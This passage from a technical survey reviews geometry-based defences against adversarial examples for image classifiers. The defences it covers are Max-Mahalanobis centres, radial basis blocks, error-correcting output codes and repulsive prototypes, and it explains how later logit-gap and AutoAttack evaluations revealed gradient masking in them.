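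Real images do not follow such a distribution, so in the 2018 paper Pang and colleagues train a network to produce features that do. The loss is still a cross-entropy, with distances to the fixed means as logits. They expected that robustness in feature space "further results in better robustness in the input space". Their theorem does not cover that step because it concerns an attacker who moves the features directly.

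In the first tests on CIFAR-10, the network had a clean accuracy of 92%. Under the basic iterative method, it kept 91.2% at a budget of 0.04 (about 10/255), 90.1% at 0.12 and 89.7% at 0.20. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points when the budget grew fivefold, which is one of the signs of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues list. The attack was almost certainly failing to optimise. When Pang's group retested the same loss for the 2019 paper, at the smaller budget of 8/255, accuracy was 9.7% under 50-step PGD and at most 1% when the attack aimed at a chosen wrong class.

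### The sample-density argument

Schmidt and colleagues showed in 2018 that learning a robust classifier can take far more training examples than learning an accurate one. Pang and colleagues justify the new loss by arguing that, although the training set is fixed, a loss can change how densely its features lie. If the features of a class lie close together, they argue, each one has enough neighbours for robust learning.

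Here, the density near a feature is the number of training features in a small region divided by the region's volume. The region is the shell between two nearby values of the loss, C and C + ΔC, because training moves features to lower loss values.

For a softmax classifier, the loss depends approximately on the gap between the correct logit and the highest other logit. When the classes have equal spreads, as in ordinary softmax and the 2018 method, the points that share a loss value form a hyperplane. The region between two such hyperplanes is unbounded, so the loss does not determine how densely the features lie. Unequal spreads, which the Gaussian mixture loss permits, turn the hyperplanes into spheres. The loss then approaches zero only as the features go to infinity if the correct class is the wider of the two, and it cannot reach zero at all if the correct class is the narrower. Pang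 and colleagues add that batch normalisation, a standard layer that rescales activations, stops the features from going to infinity.

The softmax shells also contain fewer images, because two images share a shell only if they have the same correct class and the same runner-up class. With N training images and K classes, a shell contains N/K² images on average. That is 500 on CIFAR-10, but only about 1.3 on ImageNet, which has 1.3 million images in 1,000 classes.

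The squared distance to a fixed centre avoids both problems. All N/K images of a class (5,000 on CIFAR-10) share the same set of shells, which are spheres around the centre and shrink as the loss falls. In d feature dimensions, the density is proportional to

N_y · p_y(C) / C^((d−1)/2)

where N_y is the number of training images in class y and p_y(C) describes how their loss values are distributed. (The exponent should be (d−2)/2, because a shell of fixed width in loss becomes thicker as its radius shrinks, but the slip doesn't affect the argument.)

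The calculation shows that the loss makes clusters dense, as expected of a loss that pulls every feature in a class to one point. The argument that density leads to robustness is much weaker. Schmidt and colleagues' result concerns the number of independent examples, and moving 5,000 features closer together adds no examples and no information about the images that lie between the training images. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, remark that the paper's theory is "mostly unrelated to the actual defense proposal itself", and their attack does not use it.

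### Ten evenly spaced centres

The centres all have the same length r. Among all such sets, Pang and colleagues choose one whose largest inner product between two different centres is as small as possible, which amounts to making the smallest angle as large as possible. The solution follows from the fact that a squared length cannot be negative. If M is the largest inner product,

0 ≤ ‖Σ_i μ_i‖² = K r² + Σ_{i≠j} μ_i·μ_j ≤ K r² + K(K−1)·M

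and therefore M ≥ −r²/(K−1). Equality requires that the centres sum to zero and that every pair has the same inner product. The centres are then the corners of a regular simplex, which is a line segment for two classes, an equilateral triangle for three and a regular tetrahedron for four. The arrangement needs at least K−1 feature dimensions.

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, and Pang and colleagues set r = 10. For any two centres,

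- the inner product is −100/9, or about −11.1;
- the cosine of the angle is −1/9, which makes the angle about 96°;
- the squared distance is 100 + 100 + 2 × 11.1, or about 222;
- the distance is about 14.9, and the boundary between the two classes lies halfway, about 7.45 from each centre.

The procedure constructs the centres one at a time. The first is the unit vector along the first axis. For each later centre, the procedure sets one coordinate at a time so that the inner product with each earlier centre equals −1/(K−1), then chooses one last coordinate to give the vector unit length. For three classes, this gives (1, 0), (−½, 0.866) and (−½, −0.866). Finally, the procedure multiplies every centre by r.

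Spacing the centres evenly adds little distance between them. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so random centres at radius 10 lie about 14.1 apart on average, only 5% closer than the optimal ones. The radius matters more, and it came from the 2018 paper, which chose it by cross-validation to minimise error on clean images.

With the centres in place, the loss is

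L_MMC = ½‖z − μ_y‖²

At test time the network assigns an image to the class of the nearest centre. The gradient with respect to the features is z − μ_y, so the pull towards the centre grows with distance and is zero at the centre. This fixes two faults of the prototype conformity loss: features no longer drift past their centre, and the network can no longer lower the loss by increasing the scale.

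Fixing the centres makes the method somewhat rigid. The centre for cats is as far from the centre for dogs as from the centre for lorries, whatever the images look like. Pang and colleagues suggest two variants for harder datasets, one with centres that can move a little from their assigned places and one that arranges related classes in a hierarchy, but they tested neither.

Because the scale is fixed, we can also calculate how much the feature map could stretch distances and still be robust. An ℓ∞ perturbation of 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74, and features that start exactly at their centre stay in the right class as long as they move less than 7.45. A feature map that stretched distances by a factor of less than about 4.3 would therefore be robust on such images. But like the prototype conformity loss, the Max-Mahalanobis centre loss does not limit the stretching.

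### The reported robustness

The experiments used ResNet-32, a convolutional network with about 32 layers. The table shows percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with a PGD step size of 2/255.

| Training loss | Clean | PGD, 10 steps, untargeted | PGD, 50 steps, untargeted | PGD, 50 steps, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax cross-entropy | 92.9 | 3.7 | 3.6 | ≤ 1 |
| Centre loss | 92.8 | 4.4 | 4.3 | ≤ 1 |
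| Max-Mahalanobis discriminant analysis (2018) | 92.4 | 16.5 | 9.7 | ≤ 1 |
| Gaussian mixture | 92.5 | 19.8 | 4.9 | 8.9 |
| Max-Mahalanobis centre loss, random centres | 92.3 | 29.2 | 18.4 | 20.9 |
| Max-Mahalanobis centre loss | 92.7 | 36.0 | 24.8 | 26.6 |

At face value, most of the benefit comes from the squared-distance loss, since random centres already give 18.4% and the optimal arrangement adds 6.4 points. Pang and colleagues interpret the random-centre result as evidence for the density argument. They also trained a deeper ResNet-110, which reached 31.4% under the same 50-step untargeted attack, and concluded that the loss makes good use of a larger network. On CIFAR-100, the deeper network did better than the ResNet-32 against the targeted attack (23.7% versus 15.1%) but worse against the untargeted one (16.5% versus 21.9%).

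"Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness" takes evaluation more seriously than most papers. It reports PGD results with several random restarts, finds about the same accuracy at 50, 100 and 200 steps, and cites query and transfer tests as further evidence against gradient masking. It also replaces cross-entropy in the attacks on the new loss with objectives built from that loss, and calls these attacks adaptive. The untargeted attack uses PGD to maximise L_MMC for the correct class, which drives the features away from that class's centre. The targeted attack minimises L_MMC for a chosen wrong class, which draws the features towards the wrong class's centre.

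When the budget doubled from 8/255 to 16/255 in their results, the accuracy of a network adversarially trained with ordinary cross-entropy fell from 47.8% to 16.0% under the 50-step untargeted attack, while the accuracy of the centre-loss network fell only from 24.8% to 17.5%. This comparison might have raised doubts. If the figures reflected true robustness, the network that was less robust at the smaller budget also lost its robustness far more slowly. That is possible but strange, and a weak attack is a simpler explanation.

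### Why the softmax gradient vanishes

Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and circumvented all of them. They chose the centre loss because it represents defences that replace the softmax cross-entropy and because it strengthened the 2018 method. When a defence changes the training loss, they first suspect that the standard attack loss no longer suits the network. So they looked at the logits, which are negative squared distances to the centres. The largest was typically near 0 and the others near −200.

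The geometry predicts these numbers. If the features lie exactly at the correct centre, the correct logit is 0 and the other nine are −222. (Tramèr and colleagues print the logits without the square, but distances of about 15 could not give logits near −200.) The softmax then gives each wrong class the probability

e^(−222) / (1 + 9e^(−222)) ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁹⁷

The smallest positive number that ordinary single-precision arithmetic can represent is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero for each wrong class and exactly one for the correct class. The cross-entropy gradient with respect to the input is

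(p_y − 1)·∇h_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i·∇h_i

where h_i is the logit of class i. Every coefficient in it is now exactly zero. PGD takes the sign of the gradient, and the sign of a tiny number would still point somewhere, but the sign of zero is zero and the image stays where it is.

The next table shows how dividing the logits by a constant restores the gradient, for features at their centre.

| Logits divided by | Gap between correct and wrong logits | Probability of each wrong class | Length of the cross-entropy gradient at the features |
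|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 222 | 3 × 10⁻⁹⁷ (stored as 0) | 0 |
| 10 | 22.2 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 100 | 2.2 | 0.055 | 0.11 |

The last row uses the same classifier as the first, but the network gives the correct class a probability of only about 51%. Dividing by 100 has the same effect as reducing the radius from 10 to 1 and shrinking the features to match.

A random starting point may not help an attack on the unscaled logits. On the straight line from the correct centre to a wrong one, the gap between the two logits shrinks from 222 to zero at the midpoint. A cross-entropy attack has no gradient until the gap falls to about 103, when the wrong class's probability becomes large enough to store. By then the features have moved about 4 units, more than a quarter of the way to the other centre.

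### Attacks aimed at the class centres

Large logits had also protected defensive distillation, until Carlini broke that defence by dividing the logits by a constant. Tramèr and colleagues tried the same here, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 24% to 18%. Saturation had therefore weakened the cross-entropy attack, but correcting it wasn't enough to break the defence.

The symmetry of the centres may cause part of the remaining difficulty. For features at μ_y, the nine wrong classes are equally far away and equally probable, so even a well-scaled cross-entropy gradient pulls towards all nine. The average of the nine wrong centres is −μ_y/9, so the combined pull points from μ_y towards the origin. Along that path, the features have to move the full 10 units before any other centre is as close as μ_y, whereas the boundary is only 7.45 units away on the direct path to a single wrong centre.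 This can explain only some of the failure, because real features never sit exactly at the centre, and the gradient starts to favour one class as soon as the features move closer to it. The adaptive attack on the prototype conformity loss had a similar weakness.

Tramèr and colleagues then dropped the softmax and worked from the decision rule. The network chooses the nearest centre, so the attacker picks a wrong class i and minimises

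‖φ(x′) − μ_i‖²

over the perturbed images x′ within the budget. The attack repeats this for each wrong class and succeeds if any of the attempts changes the prediction. At ε = 0.031 it left under 0.5% accuracy. It would probably also weaken a likelihood-based detector of the kind Wan and colleagues proposed, because features that move towards a class centre become more likely under that class as they go.

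Croce and Hein reached the same conclusion with AutoAttack, which they ran without adapting it to the defence. They attacked the ResNet-110 version, which had a clean accuracy of 93.52% and a reported robust accuracy of 31.4%. APGD on the cross-entropy, one of the best general-purpose attacks, lowered the accuracy by only about 4 percentage points, to 89.48%. APGD on the logit ratio lowered it to 0.49% in the untargeted version and 0.00% in the targeted one. Tramèr and colleagues had left it as an exercise for the reader to find out whether PGD on the difference between logits could bring the accuracy towards zero. Croce and Hein's results suggest that it can, although they used a normalised version of that difference.

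The 0.00% result also shows how far the features can move. If an image's features start at their class centre, they must move at least 7.45 units to change the prediction, and a perturbation of length at most 1.74 causes this move. The network must therefore stretch some distances near such an image by a factor of at least 4.3.

### What counted as adaptive

Tramèr and colleagues write that the defence came without an analysis of adaptive attacks, and that the original evaluation used PGD on the cross-entropy. The final version of Pang and colleagues' paper contradicts this, since it mentions "strong adaptive attacks" in the abstract and lists the attack objectives in an appendix. Tramèr and colleagues may have worked from an earlier version, but they do not say so. Croce and Hein's measurements support the final version's account, because a cross-entropy attack that leaves the ResNet-110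 with 89.48% accuracy is unlikely to have produced the 31.4% that Pang and colleagues report for it.

The table below compares the attacks by objective, all on CIFAR-10 at about 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues do not name their network, but their starting figure of 24% matches that of the ResNet-32.

| What the attack optimises | Who ran it | Network | Accuracy left (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Croce and Hein | ResNet-110 | 89.48 |
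| Distance from the correct centre | Pang and colleagues | ResNet-32 | 24.8 |
| Distance from the correct centre | Pang and colleagues | ResNet-110 | 31.4 |
| Distance to one wrong centre | Pang and colleagues | ResNet-32 | 26.6 |
| Distance to one wrong centre | Pang and colleagues | ResNet-110 | 34.4 |
| Distance to each wrong centre in turn | Tramèr and colleagues | probably ResNet-32 | under 0.5 |
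| Logit ratio, untargeted | Croce and Hein | ResNet-110 | 0.49 |
| Logit ratio, nine targets in turn | Croce and Hein | ResNet-110 | 0.00 |

Pang and colleagues' untargeted objective avoids the saturated softmax, which is why it does so much better than the cross-entropy. But it increases with distance from the correct centre in any direction, and many directions do not lead to another class. Suppose the attack pushes the features outwards from μ_y to 2μ_y. They are then 10 units from their own centre and the objective has risen from 0 to 50, but the prediction has not changed because the nearest wrong centre is 23 units away. At the midpoint between μ_y and a wrong centre, where the prediction is about to flip, the objective is only 28. An optimiser that maximised this objective perfectly could therefore still fail to change the prediction. Tramèr and colleagues call such attack losses inconsistent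 and found them in several of the defences they studied. The gradient, z − μ_y, is also a problem because it points in whatever direction the features already deviate from the centre. For well-trained features that deviation is small and need not point towards another class.

The targeted objective doesn't have this fault. It is the function that Tramèr and colleagues minimised, up to a factor of one half. Both papers document a difference in the number of targets, since Pang and colleagues describe a single target label for each attack and Tramèr and colleagues tried every wrong class. This could account for most of the gap. One target left 26.6% of the images correctly classified, so if attempts at different targets succeeded independently, five would be enough to go below 0.5%. They surely are not independent, since some images are harder to attack than others, but there are nine targets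 to try. Differences in step size or number of steps may also have contributed, though Pang and colleagues found no gain from more than 50 steps.

Pang and colleagues had also written down a better untargeted objective. It is the squared distance to the nearest wrong centre minus the squared distance to the correct one, each halved, and the attacker minimises it. Because all centres have the same length, the squares cancel and leave

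z·μ_y − z·μ_j

where j is the nearest wrong class. Its gradient with respect to the features is μ_y − μ_j, which has length 14.9 everywhere and never vanishes. It is also half the numerator of Croce and Hein's logit ratio, with the sign reversed. The appendix names this objective as the optimal choice for making the classifier predict a wrong label. But the PGD attacks behind the 24.8% used the simpler objective, and only the Carlini and Wagner attack used the better one.

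The defence did much worse against that attack. With pixels scaled from 0 to 1, the average ℓ2 perturbation that fooled the centre-loss network was 0.17, compared with 0.07 for the ordinary softmax network and 0.63 for one adversarially trained with cross-entropy. The usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 is about three times the centre-loss network's average.

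## Radial basis outputs and error-correcting codes

The Max-Mahalanobis centre loss resisted standard attacks largely because its softmax saturated. Two other defences from 2019 also classify by closeness to a target and pass their scores through functions that saturate. One adds hidden units that respond only near learned centres. The other gives each class a binary code word and picks the word closest to the network's outputs. Both lost nearly all their measured robustness when attackers stopped using the final probabilities to construct their attacks.

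### Units that respond only near a centre

The output of a linear unit, w·f, grows without limit as the features f move in the direction of w. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed this linearity for adversarial examples. A radial basis unit instead has a centre c in feature space and outputs

φ = exp(−β · D(f, c))

where D is a squared distance and β controls how quickly the response falls off. The output is 1 at the centre and approaches 0 far away from it. Goodfellow and colleagues had found that shallow radial basis networks resisted attacks fairly well but that deep ones were hard to train. Asgari Taghanaki, Abhishek and colleagues (2019), in *A Kernelized Manifold Mapping to Diminish the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations*, therefore kept an ordinary convolutional network and added radial basis blocks to its layers.

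Their distance is

D(f, c) = (f − c)ᵀ Ψ⁻¹ (f − c)

If Ψ is the identity matrix, this is the ordinary squared distance, which treats every feature as equally relevant. The Mahalanobis distance bases Ψ on the features' covariance matrix, but the features keep changing during training, so Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues learn Ψ instead. They write it as AAᵀ, which prevents negative distances, and train A together with the centres, the widths and the rest of the network on the usual cross-entropy loss.

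They expected the flat part of the curve to give protection, since a small change in features far from a centre hardly affects the response. With β = 1 and ordinary distance u, the size of the slope is 2u·exp(−u²), which peaks at 0.86 when u is about 0.7 and drops to 0.0007 by u = 3.

However, a bounded response can still have a steep slope. The maximum slope grows without limit with the square root of β, and the network multiplies each response by a weight that is also unbounded. A unit that helps to tell two classes apart must respond differently to them, so its output must change somewhere between them. Each layer, including the last one before the softmax, also passes on the unbounded convolutional features as well as the radial basis outputs.

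### The MNIST result under a different attack loss

Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tested a three-layer network on MNIST with and without the blocks. The table shows accuracy in per cent. The momentum attack is a variant of iterative FGSM that averages the gradient over steps, and SPSA estimates the gradient from the network's outputs alone.

| Attack | ε (ℓ∞) | Steps | Plain network | With radial basis blocks |
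|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 99.30 | 99.42 |
| FGSM | 0.3 | 1 | 9.68 | 85.82 |
| Basic iterative method | 0.3 | 5 | 0.70 | 78.87 |
| Momentum attack | 0.3 | 10 | 0.51 | 64.25 |
| PGD | 0.1 | 40 | 13.65 | 81.57 |
| SPSA | 0.3 | not stated | 32.00 | 70.92 |

The gradient attacks at the full budget took at most ten steps, and the longer PGD attack had only a third of that budget. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues did check for gradient masking, and found that iterative attacks beat FGSM, larger budgets lowered accuracy, and SPSA did not beat the momentum attack. Their evidence on transfer attacks came from a different task, outlining skin lesions in photographs.

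Croce and Hein retrained the network with the published code and attacked it at ε = 0.3. Its accuracy was 98.86% on clean inputs, 30.50% under APGD on the cross-entropy, and 0.00% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack result was the largest drop from a reported figure in their evaluation.

In the separate PGD runs, the attack's objective mattered far more than its step size or momentum. Six versions of PGD on the cross-entropy, with different step sizes and with or without momentum, all left accuracy between 20.2% and 20.6%. When the same six versions used the gap between the correct logit and the highest other logit, each left 0.00%. With the prototype conformity loss, by contrast, the step size mattered more.

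A vanishing cross-entropy gradient is the most likely explanation, though Croce and Hein do not diagnose this network individually. If a single wrong class dominates the others, the gradients of the cross-entropy and the logit gap point in the same direction and differ only in length. PGD under an ℓ∞ budget ignores the length, so both losses should produce the same step unless one gradient has rounded to zero. The features and weights are unbounded, so the logits can grow large enough for this to happen.

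Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs, also reduced accuracy to 0.00%. SPSA's failure in the original tests was therefore weak evidence against gradient masking, although the two attacks ran on different copies of the network.

In the original experiments, the blocks improved the clustering, raising the silhouette score from 0.26 to 0.43. This score runs from −1 to 1 and compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. The better clustering did not carry over to robustness under AutoAttack.

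### Classes as code words

Verma and Swami (2019), in *Error Correcting Output Codes Improve Probability Estimation and Adversarial Robustness*, borrowed their targets from coding theory, which studies how to send messages over a noisy channel. Each class has a code word made of plus and minus ones, and the network learns to output the word for the correct class. Four classes could have these seven-bit words:

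| Class | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | + | + | + | + | + | + | + |
| Dog | − | − | − | − | + | + | + |
| Ship | − | − | + | + | − | − | + |
| Lorry | − | + | − | + | − | + | − |

Each column divides the classes into two groups in a different way. For instance, bit 5 separates the animals from the vehicles, and bit 1 separates cats from everything else. Any two codewords differ in four places, so their Hamming distance is 4. A code with minimum distance d can correct up to (d − 1)/2 wrong bits, rounded down, so this code can correct one.

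Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a cat so that bit 5 of the output flips. The output now differs from the codeword for cat in one place and from those for ship and lorry in three, so the classifier still answers "cat". If bit 6 also flips, cat and ship tie with two differences each. If bit 1 flips as well, the output is one bit away from "ship" and three away from "cat", so the classifier wrongly answers "ship".

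For ten classes, Verma and Swami used rows of a Hadamard matrix as codewords, any two of which differ in exactly half their bits. A 16-bit code can therefore correct three wrong bits, and a 32-bit code can correct seven. Four separate networks each predict a quarter of the bits, which should make simultaneous errors less likely.

The networks output real numbers z_i, which the tanh function squashes into the range from −1 to 1. If a_{k,i} is bit i of class k's word, the class score and probability are

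s_k = Σ_i a_{k,i} · tanh(z_i)

p_k = max(s_k, 0) / Σ_j max(s_j, 0)

Treated as vectors, the code words all have the same length, so the word with the highest score is also the nearest. The words are in effect another set of fixed class centres. Hadamard words are at right angles to one another, while the ten Max-Mahalanobis centres are about 96° apart.

The error-correcting guarantee limits the damage from a given number of wrong bits, but it doesn't limit how many bits one perturbation can flip. Verma and Swami acknowledge that an attacker's noise, unlike the noise in coding theory, is not random. They also consider how far a perturbation can move the logits. For small changes, the logits move by at most the norm of their Jacobian (the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the pixels) times the size of the perturbation. They observed similar Jacobian norms for ordinary and code-word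 outputs, and inferred that an attacker would need a larger perturbation when the code words are farther apart. The Jacobian norm is the right quantity to look at, but it describes only the immediate surroundings of an image, and the logits may change much faster elsewhere within the allowed perturbation.

### Forty per cent accuracy on images that could all be grey

Verma and Swami trained their networks without adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, the 32-bit version had 89.1% clean accuracy and 57.4% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.031. Under the same attack, they measured 47.0% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network.

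The paper's graph of accuracy against perturbation budget gave reason to doubt the attack, because accuracy on MNIST is still nearly 40% at ε = 0.5. That budget is half the pixel range, enough to turn every image into the same grey square. The classifier would have to give every square the same label, so with ten classes of similar size it would be right about a tenth of the time. PGD therefore missed adversarial examples on roughly 30% of the images, even though they can be constructed without a gradient.

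Verma and Swami cited the grey image to explain why accuracy fell sharply around ε = 0.5, and they took the fall towards zero at larger budgets as "crucial evidence" of genuine robustness. Tramèr and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion, because accuracy should already have been near its floor at 0.5. Even a fall to zero at that budget would have been weak evidence of robustness, since the prototype conformity network had also passed a large-budget test.

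### A sigmoid, two logarithms and a softmax

Tramèr and colleagues traced the likely fault to the code that turned bits into a loss. It applied a sigmoid (an S-shaped function such as tanh) to each output, took the logarithm of the combined scores and fed the result to a softmax. The cross-entropy then took another logarithm. On paper the first logarithm is harmless, since the softmax exponentiates its inputs and so recovers the normalised scores. In finite-precision arithmetic, the chain can lose the gradient at several points:

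- The slope of tanh is 1 at zero but only 0.00018 at z = 5. Beyond about z = 9, single-precision arithmetic rounds tanh to exactly 1 and its slope to zero.
- The logarithm of a score near zero is a large negative number with a very steep slope, and at zero it is minus infinity.

The published formula also replaces negative scores with zero, which would be a problem even in exact arithmetic. In the four-class example, a perfect cat output scores 7 for cat and −1 for each other class, so the probability of cat is exactly 1. If an attacker lowers the output for bit 5 from 1 to 0, the scores for ship and lorry rise from −1 to 0, while the cat's falls from 7 to 6. The probability of cat remains exactly 1 throughout, and the cross-entropy gradient is zero. With Hadamard words, the other scores start at 0 instead of −1, so the flat region is smaller, but any class whose score falls below zero still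 contributes no gradient.

Tramèr and colleagues removed the sigmoid and the logarithm and replaced the cross-entropy with Carlini and Wagner's logit-gap loss. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031 fell below 20%. They then targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five random starting points, and counted the attack on an image as successful if any step of any attempt succeeded. Accuracy then fell below 5%.

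### Attacking the bits directly

*Challenging the adversarial robustness of DNNs based on error-correcting output codes* (Zhang, Tondi and colleagues, 2020) confirmed the weakness when the attacker had the harder task of producing a chosen wrong class. The attack uses the logits before tanh to find the bit that agrees least with the target's code word, then pushes that bit towards it while keeping the perturbation small. It repeats this until every bit agrees, which is more agreement than the decoder requires.

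On CIFAR-10, attacking the bits directly and skipping the decoder succeeded on 98.6% of 300 images. The reported distortion corresponds to a typical change of about 3 brightness steps out of 255 per pixel value, only about a fifth more than Carlini and Wagner's attack needed against an ordinary network. Skipping the decoder helped most with longer codewords. On a traffic-sign task with 32 classes and 32 bits, attacking the class scores succeeded 42.3% of the time, while attacking the bits succeeded 93.3% of the time.

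Verma and Swami had also hoped that their classifier would at least assign low confidence to adversarial examples. By requiring a larger margin on every bit, Zhang and colleagues raised the average probability of the wrong target class from 0.546 to 0.993, higher than the 0.908 that clean images received for their correct class. The attack's success rate fell only from 88.0% to 82.7%, though it needed somewhat larger perturbations.

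### Separate networks and longer codes

Code words may still help when the networks behind them really are independent. Philippon and Gagné (2023), in *Improved Robustness Against Adaptive Attacks With Ensembles and Error-Correcting Output Codes*, compared 16-bit versions on CIFAR-10, trained without adversarial examples. At ε = 0.031, their strongest attack left

- 1.4% when groups of four bits shared most of their layers;
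- 7.1% when pairs of bits did;
- 26.4% when every bit had its own network.

Ensembles of ordinary ten-class networks kept almost no accuracy, so independence combined with different tasks seems to help. A longer code did not help. A 32-bit code can correct seven errors instead of three, but with separate networks it kept 25.0% accuracy. If the distance between code words were the main source of robustness, doubling it should have raised accuracy.

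The 26.4% is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and probably a loose one. The same PGD attack left accuracy at 41.1% when Philippon and Gagné counted only its final images, and at 26.4% when they kept the last successful image from each run. The attack often found an adversarial example and then moved away from it, which suggests that it had not converged and that a better optimiser might find more.

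Their networks also provide a check on the role of tanh. They trained each bit with a hinge loss, which stops pushing a logit once it reaches 1 on the correct side, where tanh still has a slope of 0.42. Removing tanh before the attack then made little difference, leaving accuracy at 27.5%, compared with 26.6% under the logit-gap loss. This fits the view that saturated outputs, not the code itself, hid the gradient in the 2019 version. *Contrastive ECOC* (2025) proposes learning the code words for adversarial defence.

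### Flat losses over movable features

Both defences made the loss nearly flat wherever the network was confident, but small changes to the input could still change the logits. In the error-correcting code network, a perturbation that moves a logit from +5 to −5 flips its bit, although tanh is almost flat at both values. An attack through tanh therefore starts with a gradient about 5,000 times weaker than at zero, while an attack on the logit avoids this problem. In the radial basis network, the logit-gap attack reduced accuracy to zero even though it still had to pass through the Gaussian units, so the obstacle there was the conversion of logits into a cross-entropy loss.

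## Repulsive prototypes and layer-by-layer geometric training

By the end of 2020, new attacks had removed nearly all the measured robustness of the four main defences described so far. Two later papers again report robustness from class geometry without adversarial training. Serban, Poll and Visser (2021), in *Deep Repulsive Prototypes for Adversarial Robustness*, measured 51.3% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10, which would put their method close to good adversarial training with a fraction of the computation. Ren, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, train a network one layer at a time and report that it withstands attacks better than an ordinary network. Neither paper reports tests against the kinds of attack that defeated the earlier defences.

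### Prototypes on a hypersphere

Serban and colleagues took the idea of fixing well-separated prototypes before training from *Hyperspherical Prototype Networks* (Mettes, van der Pol and Snoek, 2019), which covers ordinary classification and regression and contains no adversarial tests. If a prototype is the mean of its class's features, it moves every time the network's weights change, so training pulls the features toward a moving target. To avoid this, Mettes and colleagues place the prototypes on a sphere of radius 1 before training and leave them there.

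As with the Max-Mahalanobis centres, the ideal arrangement makes the largest cosine between any two prototypes as small as possible. Moving only the closest pair at each step is slow, so Mettes and colleagues use gradient descent to minimise an average over all K prototypes,

(1/K) · Σ_i max_{j≠i} cos(p_i, p_j)

and rescale every prototype to length 1 after each step. The network then minimises

(1 − cos θ)²

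where θ is the angle between its output and the prototype of the correct class. At test time it picks the prototype with the highest cosine. The length of the output affects neither the loss nor the prediction, so the network cannot lower this loss by scaling up its features, as it could with the prototype conformity loss.

On CIFAR-100, this gave 65.0% clean accuracy with 100 output dimensions and 63.0% with 25. Softmax cross-entropy gave 64.4%. The advantage was larger where training images were scarce. On a set of 200 bird species with about 30 images each, accuracy was 47.3%, compared with 43.1% for softmax cross-entropy.

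Even clean accuracy depended on more than the separation between prototypes. Giving each class its own coordinate axis puts every pair of prototypes at right angles, slightly further apart than the closest pair from Mettes and colleagues' procedure, but accuracy was only 62.1%. Lindström, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues (2024), in *A Coding-Theoretic Analysis of Hyperspherical Prototypical Learning Geometry*, found that accuracy also depends on which class gets which prototype. Some of their arrangements put similar classes, such as leopard and lion, at opposite poles of the sphere, and the networks trained with them were less accurate.

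Lindström and colleagues also show that extra dimensions cannot improve on the even spacing of the Max-Mahalanobis centres. For ten classes, these centres are about 96° apart and require only nine dimensions.

### Repulsion without a limit

Serban and colleagues start from a problem with two classes. They look for two spheres in the network's output space, with centres c₁ and c₂ and radii R₁ and R₂, that minimise

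R₁² + R₂² − s·‖c₁ − c₂‖²

The constant s sets the strength of the repulsion. The constraints require each sphere to contain all of its own class's outputs and none of the other class's. Solving this problem would give small spheres that are far apart.

In practice, they drop the constraints and solve the problem in two steps. They first push the prototypes apart by gradient descent, before training the network on any images. They then train the network to map each image close to the prototype of its class. For K classes, the repulsion step minimises a term in the radii minus s times the sum of the distances d(c_i, c_j) over all pairs.

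Without the constraints, the radii do not depend on the data, and the repulsion term has no minimum, so the distance between prototypes depends on when gradient descent stops. Serban and colleagues ran 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, which they describe as enough to obtain large distances.

If d is the squared Euclidean distance, as in the two-class formula, these steps enlarge the starting arrangement without changing its shape. Each step multiplies every prototype's offset from their common mean by the same factor, which is 1.2 for ten classes and s = 1, so a hundred steps would multiply the distances by about 80 million. If d is the unsquared distance, the distances grow linearly, and those between close prototypes grow proportionally more, so the spacing becomes more even.

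The paper uses the symbol ε both for the radius of a sphere in the output space and for the attacker's budget. Serban and colleagues argue that because the prototypes are further apart than ε, the networks should also withstand larger values of ε. But this compares a distance in the output space with a distance in pixel space. The feature map's Lipschitz constant relates the two, and the method does not control it.

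Mygdalis and Pitas (2023), in *Exploiting One-Class Classification Optimization Objectives for Increasing Adversarial Robustness*, keep the constraints that Serban and colleagues dropped. Their loss learns a radius for each class and penalises any image whose features fall outside its own class's sphere or inside another's. Like Serban and colleagues' loss, it applies only to clean images, so it has no more influence on how far an attack can move the features. They tested it only with transferred PGD examples.

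### A distance that acts as a similarity

The loss for the second stage, as printed, is the sum over training images of

(1 − d(f(x), p_y))²

where f(x) is the network's output and p_y the prototype of the correct class. Serban and colleagues state that d is the same distance as in the repulsion step and that the loss brings outputs close to their prototypes. If d is a distance, the formula does something else. An output exactly at its prototype has d = 0 and a loss of 1. The loss reaches zero at distance 1 and is back at 1 at distance 2. Training would therefore spread each class over a shell of radius 1 around its prototype.

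If d is the cosine, the loss is the one from hyperspherical prototype networks and does what the text describes. But the repulsion step cannot use the cosine, because maximising the sum of cosines would pull the prototypes together. Most likely, d stands for a distance in the repulsion step and a similarity in the loss. Serban's doctoral thesis, *Designing Robust Autonomous Systems* (2022), includes the paper as a chapter and prints the same formula.

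A network trained on the literal formula could also classify well, because if the prototypes are far enough apart, an output at distance 1 from its own prototype is still much closer to it than to any other. The clean accuracy therefore does not show whether the formula was used as written.

Under the cosine reading, only the directions of the prototypes count, so the large separation that gives the method its name would play almost no part in the trained classifier. For ten classes, repulsion can widen the angles between prototypes only from about 90°, which is already typical of random directions in 100 dimensions, to 96°. Under the literal reading, the distances still count, but the problem of scale remains, because a network whose outputs lie thousands of units apart may also stretch small input changes by a factor of thousands.

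### The reported robustness

Serban and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, on clean images only. The table compares its results, in per cent, with those of adversarially trained networks at ε = 8/255. Most of the comparison figures come from earlier papers, and several of those networks are larger than the ResNet-18. "Early stopping" is adversarial training that ends before the network overfits.

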